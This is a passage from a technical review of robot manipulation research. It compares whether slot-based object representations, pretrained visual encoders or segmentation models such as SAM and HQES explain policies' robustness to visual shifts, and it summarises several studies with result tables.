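Moving the external camera also lowered OA-WAM's success on the real robot, by 20 points on one task and 30 on another. OA-WAM calculates object positions as if that camera were still where it was in training. A fixed address helps the policy select the right cup, but the arm misses if the calculated position is wrong. In simulation, using the wrist camera to correct the positions raised success with a moved camera from 89.9% to 92.6%. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested this correction on the real arm.

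## Robustness from pretrained features and segmentation models without slots

OA-WAM finds its objects with SAM 3, so its robustness isn't evidence for unsupervised slots. Even when a policy does use unsupervised slots, its robustness may come from pretrained features instead. The slot policies of Chapin and colleagues build on DINOv2, a backbone with 86 million parameters trained on 142 million images, and the slot layers add only about two million parameters. If DINOv2's features barely change under new lighting, the slots will probably barely change either. Nazirjonov and colleagues found that DINO-WM, which has no slots, also kept much of its success under new colours. And if a policy mainly needs separated objects, a segmentation model trained on masks should provide them better than a model trained without masks.

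### Which pretrained encoders withstand a visual shift

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 frozen encoders without slots. For each encoder, they trained small policies on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave, with 10 demonstrations per task. They then changed the lighting or textures, or added one, three or nine objects.

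Four of the encoders were designed for robotics, and most had learned from videos of people handling objects. Two of them, R3M and VIP, did very well in familiar scenes, but after the shifts the best of the four ranked seventh out of 15. One version of a third, MVP, fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. More training data didn't reliably help either. The DINOv2 encoder did worse than the older DINO both before and after the shifts, although it was derived from a larger model trained on over a hundred times as many images.

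The 2026 results of Chapin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Policies with R3M features never succeeded after a shift, and policies with VC-1, which also learned from videos of people, averaged 10% success in MetaWorld and 3% on the real arm. But both encoders supplied only a global feature, which could also explain the policies' poor performance.

Ten of the 15 encoders were vision transformers, which use attention to collect information from image patches. To test how well their attention picked out objects, Burns and colleagues measured how much each transformer's last-layer attention map overlapped with the true object masks in a set of photographs. Encoders with higher overlap gave policies that did better after a shift, including when distractors were added. Neither accuracy at classifying photographs nor a preference for shape over texture predicted robustness.

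A simplified global feature shows why attention could matter. Suppose it is a weighted mean of the patch values,

$$z = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

and a new tablecloth changes the value of every cloth patch by $\Delta$. Then $z$ changes by $\Delta$ times the total weight on the cloth. An encoder that puts 10% of its attention there passes on a sixth as much of the change as one that puts 60% there. Real transformers also mix patches in earlier layers, so this is only part of the story.

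If the explanation is right, picking out objects helps, as advocates of slots argue, but an ordinary encoder can learn to do it without slots. However, the evidence is a correlation across ten encoders that differ in many other ways. For example, DINO and MoCo learned from images with randomly altered colours and added blur, while MVP did not. Such training directly discourages features that depend on colour, so it could explain the robustness, with good attention maps as a by-product.

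In a small real-robot test with new lighting and placements, a policy that started from MoCo-v3 picked up a screwdriver in 4 of 10 trials, and one that started from MVP never did. Without success rates in the original conditions, it's unclear how much of this difference the shift caused.

Evidence from a later study is harder to attribute to the choice of encoder. *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (2025) found that DINO and a related method, iBOT, outperformed masked autoencoding, the method behind MVP, on control and perception tasks. Their advantage shrank when they were trained on images that did not centre on a single object, and this decline correlated strongly with a reduced ability to form object-centric representations. The paper's method, SlotMIM, improved robot learning by limiting the number of visual categories the encoder can use, which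 encourages it to group patches into objects. Object structure therefore seems useful even without Slot Attention, and large-scale pretraining doesn't always produce it.

### What learning without labels preserves

Slot models also learn without labels, and this alone might make their features more robust. *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on image classification. In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a plane, so a network could get every label right by reading only the digit. At test time, the digits and photographs were paired randomly, and the network had to classify the photograph.

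They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features, once with the original pairing and once with random pairs. This is the same distinction as between old and retrained probes in the section on measurement. The table shows percent accuracy on random pairs, where guessing gives 50. The middle column is calculated from their reported accuracies and differences.

| How the encoder learned | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
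|---|---|---|
| From labels | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| By reconstructing images (mean of four methods) | 50.6 | 79.9 |
| By matching altered copies of an image (mean of three) | 51.3 | 86.1 |

The encoder trained on labels retained almost no useful information about the photograph. The unsupervised encoders retained a lot, but the original classifiers did not use it. Similarly, better features may not help a robot policy trained with one tablecloth until it trains on more varied scenes.

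The encoders learned from the experiment's own images, so the advantage came from the training objective rather than large-scale pretraining. Unsupervised encoders also did better than supervised ones on tissue slides and satellite photographs with strong artificial correlations. None of these encoders used slots, so a slot model's advantage over a supervised encoder could come from learning without labels. This is one more reason to compare the slot model with an unsupervised encoder.

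### Segmentation models against slot models

The second part of the rival explanation concerns segmentation. Rubinstein and colleagues compared three slot models with two segmentation models on synthetic scenes that neither segmentation model had trained on. The segmentation models were HQES, trained on 151,000 images with mask labels, and SAM, a predecessor of SAM 3, trained on 11 million. The table gives FG-ARI and mBO scores.

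| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 / 43.6 | 67.6 / 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 / 34.5 | 71.1 / 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 / 44.2 | 71.1 / 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 / 65.4 | 87.2 / 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 / 73.5 | 84.7 / 69.7 |

On MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene, HQES more than doubled the best slot model's mBO. For images like these, slot models are no longer the best way to obtain accurate object masks.

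To find out whether better masks make recognition more robust, Rubinstein and colleagues built OCCAM, which needs no training of its own:

1. A segmentation model or a slot model divides the image into masks.
2. For each mask, OCCAM turns everything else grey and crops the image to the region.
3. A pretrained encoder such as CLIP classifies each crop.
4. OCCAM chooses one crop as the foreground and returns its class.

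One of the tests was ImageNet-D, which contains generated images of objects in unlikely places, such as plates in a swimming pool. With SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, OCCAM classified 78.5% of the images correctly using HQES masks and 71.5% using FT-DINOSAUR masks.

These two figures depend on how OCCAM makes the choice in step 4. With $x_m$ for the crop from mask $m$ and $y$ for the correct label, it used

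$$m^* = \arg\max_m \, p(y \mid x_m).$$

The rule picked the crop that the encoder was most likely to classify correctly, which requires knowing the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this and use the rule to measure mask quality, not as a practical method. Their alternative needs no label and chooses the crop on which five CLIP models are most certain on average.

The next table compares the two rules, with CLIP as the classifier. ImageNet-9 puts objects on backgrounds from other classes, Waterbirds puts land birds on water and water birds on land, and UrbanCars does much the same with cars. The last two columns give accuracy for the worst-performing group of images.

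| Masks and choice of foreground | ImageNet-D | ImageNet-9 | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 17.6 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, no label | 52.4 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 95.2 |
| HQES, no label | 60.4 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 95.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, true label | 57.7 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 98.4 |
| HQES, true label | 68.0 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 100.0 |

All the main results, including the perfect score on UrbanCars, use the true label. The SigLIP result has no label-free version, so 78.5% and 71.5% are best read as the scores the masks would allow if something else selected the right object.

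The rule may also favour HQES because HQES can produce any number of masks, while FT-DINOSAUR always had five slots. The rule succeeds if any crop gets the right class, so on a two-class task, a classifier that guesses at random on each crop would succeed $1-0.5^5 \approx 97\%$ of the time with five crops and 99.9% with ten. The effect seems small, at least on Waterbirds. In a sample of 100 images, the rule chose something other than the bird only five times, and true bird masks gave 96.7%, close to the 96.0% that HQES reached with this rule.

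Without the label, HQES was still ahead of FT-DINOSAUR by 3 to 8 points on three datasets and tied on the fourth. Masks helped greatly on ImageNet-D, but on ImageNet-9 masks from both models did worse than the whole image. Selecting the right object is evidently a large part of the problem. On ordinary photographs, the label-free rule identified the main object almost as reliably as the true label did, so it seems to fail mainly when the background is misleading. An instruction such as "pick up the red cube" gives a robot some help by naming the object.

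Removing the background also doesn't eliminate every effect of a shift. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower for animals in unusual surroundings than for animals in typical ones. With HQES masks and the true label, the gap was still 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the unusual photographs are simply harder.

OCCAM uses slot models only to produce masks. CLIP then encodes each crop, so the test doesn't measure the content of the slots, which a slot-based policy would receive as input.

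### Segmentation masks in robot policies

*Composing Pre-Trained Object-Centric Representations for Robotics From "What" and "Where" Foundation Models* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced POCR, a system that passes segmented objects to a policy. SAM segments the image, and POCR discards the background and matches the remaining masks to those in a reference image, so the objects stay in the same order. A pretrained encoder, LIV, then encodes each object separately, and POCR adds the object's bounding-box coordinates. The comparison policy used LIV on the whole image.

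| Test | POCR | LIV on the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot, familiar scene | 70% | 40% |
| Real robot, a pear added | 60% | 20% |
| Real robot, a blue cloth added | 50% | 0% |
| Simulation, familiar scene | 79.3% | 49.3% |
| Simulation, two objects added | 76.0% | 27.0% |

The blue cloth poses nearly the same problem as the tablecloth, and POCR kept most of its success with it while the other policy lost all of its success. Each real-robot figure comes from only 10 trials, but simulations with three seeds and 100 trials per seed show the same pattern for added objects.

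Much of POCR's lead came from the coordinates. Without them, its success at picking up a cup in the familiar simulated scene fell from 79.3% to 63.7%, about half of its 30-point lead. On a second task, putting rubbish in a bin, it lost about three quarters of its lead. Removing background masks mattered even more. Without that step, success on the cup task was 33.0%, lower than with no segmentation. As in OCCAM, masks helped only when something selected the relevant ones.

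*Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents GROOT, in which a person selects the relevant objects by scribbling on them in a single frame. A tracking model follows their masks through the demonstrations and during use. GROOT uses a depth camera to turn each mask into a cloud of 3D points, in coordinates fixed to the robot's base. The table shows success rates (%) averaged over three simulated LIBERO tasks. "Mild" and "strong" are the two levels of each shift.

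| Policy | Familiar | New background, mild / strong | Moved camera, mild / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-RNN (whole images) | 57 | 25 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| VIOLA (general object proposals) | 79 | 74 / 18 | 2 / 2 |
| MAE-Policy (randomly hidden patches) | 74 | 56 / 30 | 59 / 33 |
| GROOT | 73 | 69 / 68 | 72 / 58 |

GROOT performed no better than two of the methods it was compared with in familiar scenes, but its performance dropped very little when the background changed. VIOLA also represents objects, but it failed under strong changes. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its use of object proposals that aren't limited to the objects the task needs.

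Segmentation alone can't account for these results. The 3D points describe geometry, so a new cloth can affect the policy only by spoiling the masks or the depth measurements. Robustness to a moved camera depends on having depth measurements and knowing the camera's new position. Even with both, early versions performed poorly under large camera changes until training included point clouds with randomly hidden parts.

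### Latency, flickering masks and the case for slots

POCR takes up to 1.6 seconds to process an image, and SAM's mask generation accounts for 1.5 seconds of that. A controller that acts 20 times per second would have to issue 32 commands in that time. POCR can tolerate the delay because its policy chooses only a handful of key positions per task. GROOT avoids most of the delay by tracking objects instead of segmenting every frame, and it controls the arm at 20 Hz. Latency is therefore a serious problem for running SAM on every frame, but not for segmentation in general.

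SAM can also outline an object in one frame and miss it in the next. In POCR, splitting a pot into two parts did no harm as long as the split stayed the same, but missing the object to be grasped could make the robot fail. POCR assigned 94.4% of masks to the right object overall, but only 76.5% on a task of putting a phone on its base.

Chapin and colleagues blame delay and flicker for the failure of their own SAM policy, though they gave it no object positions. In *STORM*, a similar SAM policy received the centre of each mask. It still succeeded in only 45.8% of familiar MetaWorld trials, compared with 73.8% for dense features from the same backbone, and in none of the real-robot trials. *STORM* suggests that the features needed tuning. POCR may have done better because it removed background masks and acted only at key positions, but no experiment has tested these explanations separately.

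Slot models avoid several of these difficulties. They need no mask labels, and they compute the objects and their descriptions in one pass per frame. The slot model of Chapin and colleagues has 88 million parameters, compared with about 400 million for SAM and DINOv2 together. Its short list of 10 vectors is an advantage over dense features but not over the SAM policy, which also received 10 vectors.

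Slot layers need fewer labels, but this matters less now that anyone can download a segmentation model. It would matter more where such a model works poorly, because slot layers can keep learning from unlabelled robot video, while retraining a segmentation model usually requires new masks.

### Comparisons that hold the backbone fixed

*STORM* provides a useful test of whether slots add anything to the pretrained features they group, because its policies share an architecture and the DINOv2 backbone. The table shows success rates in percent, first in familiar scenes and then averaged over changes in appearance and added distractors.

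| Input to the policy | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, dense features | 73.8 → 39.6 | 78.9 → 70.3 | 22.0 → 0.1 |
| DINOv2, trained further | 71.8 → 43.8 | 77.5 → 65.3 | 40.2 → 12.4 |
| DINOSAUR slots | 73.2 → 46.0 | 77.3 → 73.2 | 40.1 → 27.2 |
| STORM slots | 74.8 → 52.3 | 89.6 → 83.1 | 55.2 → 41.9 |

Ordinary slots improved robustness slightly in simulation and substantially on the real robot. STORM's slots did better, but they were trained on images paired with object names, so their results are not evidence for fully unsupervised slots. The slot layers also received further training on demonstration images, while the dense features stayed frozen. When the slot layers were trained only on the demonstrations, success after the shifts in MetaWorld was 32.5%, lower than with dense features. The gain therefore depends on first training the slot layers on varied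 images, not just on adding Slot Attention to a good backbone.

The main comparisons differ in how well they isolate the effect of objects:

| Comparison | Same pretrained features? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR slots and dense DINOv2 in *STORM* | Yes | Extra training for the slot layers, number of vectors |
| Slots and dense DINOv2 in Chapin and colleagues | Yes | Extra training, number of vectors, memory between frames |
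| POCR and LIV on the whole image | Yes | Coordinates, removal of the background |
| HQES and slot masks in OCCAM | Yes, CLIP or SigLIP classifies both | Mask labels, number of masks |
| GROOT and image-based policies | No | Depth, camera calibration, a marked frame |
| Slot planner and DINO-WM | No, DINOv3 and DINOv2 | Predictor, training on the task's images |
| The 15 encoders of Burns and colleagues | No, the encoder is what varies | Training data, objective, image alterations |

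In the first three comparisons, separating objects gave better average results under shift than using unseparated features from the same encoder, so pretrained features probably don't fully explain the robustness. The grouping method also matters, since k-means groups of the same features did worse than slots in Kapl and colleagues' question-answering tests.

The evidence that the objects should come from unsupervised slots is much weaker. In OCCAM, where both methods separate objects, masks from segmentation models did better overall than masks from slots. *STORM* and Chapin et al. both compared slots with SAM masks in robot policies, but their SAM policies did poorly even in familiar scenes, so the results are weak evidence about robustness. A fairer test would compare DINOv2 slots with DINOv2 features averaged within well-tracked masks. Both policies would get the same position information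 and the same number of vectors, and would then be tested with a different tablecloth.
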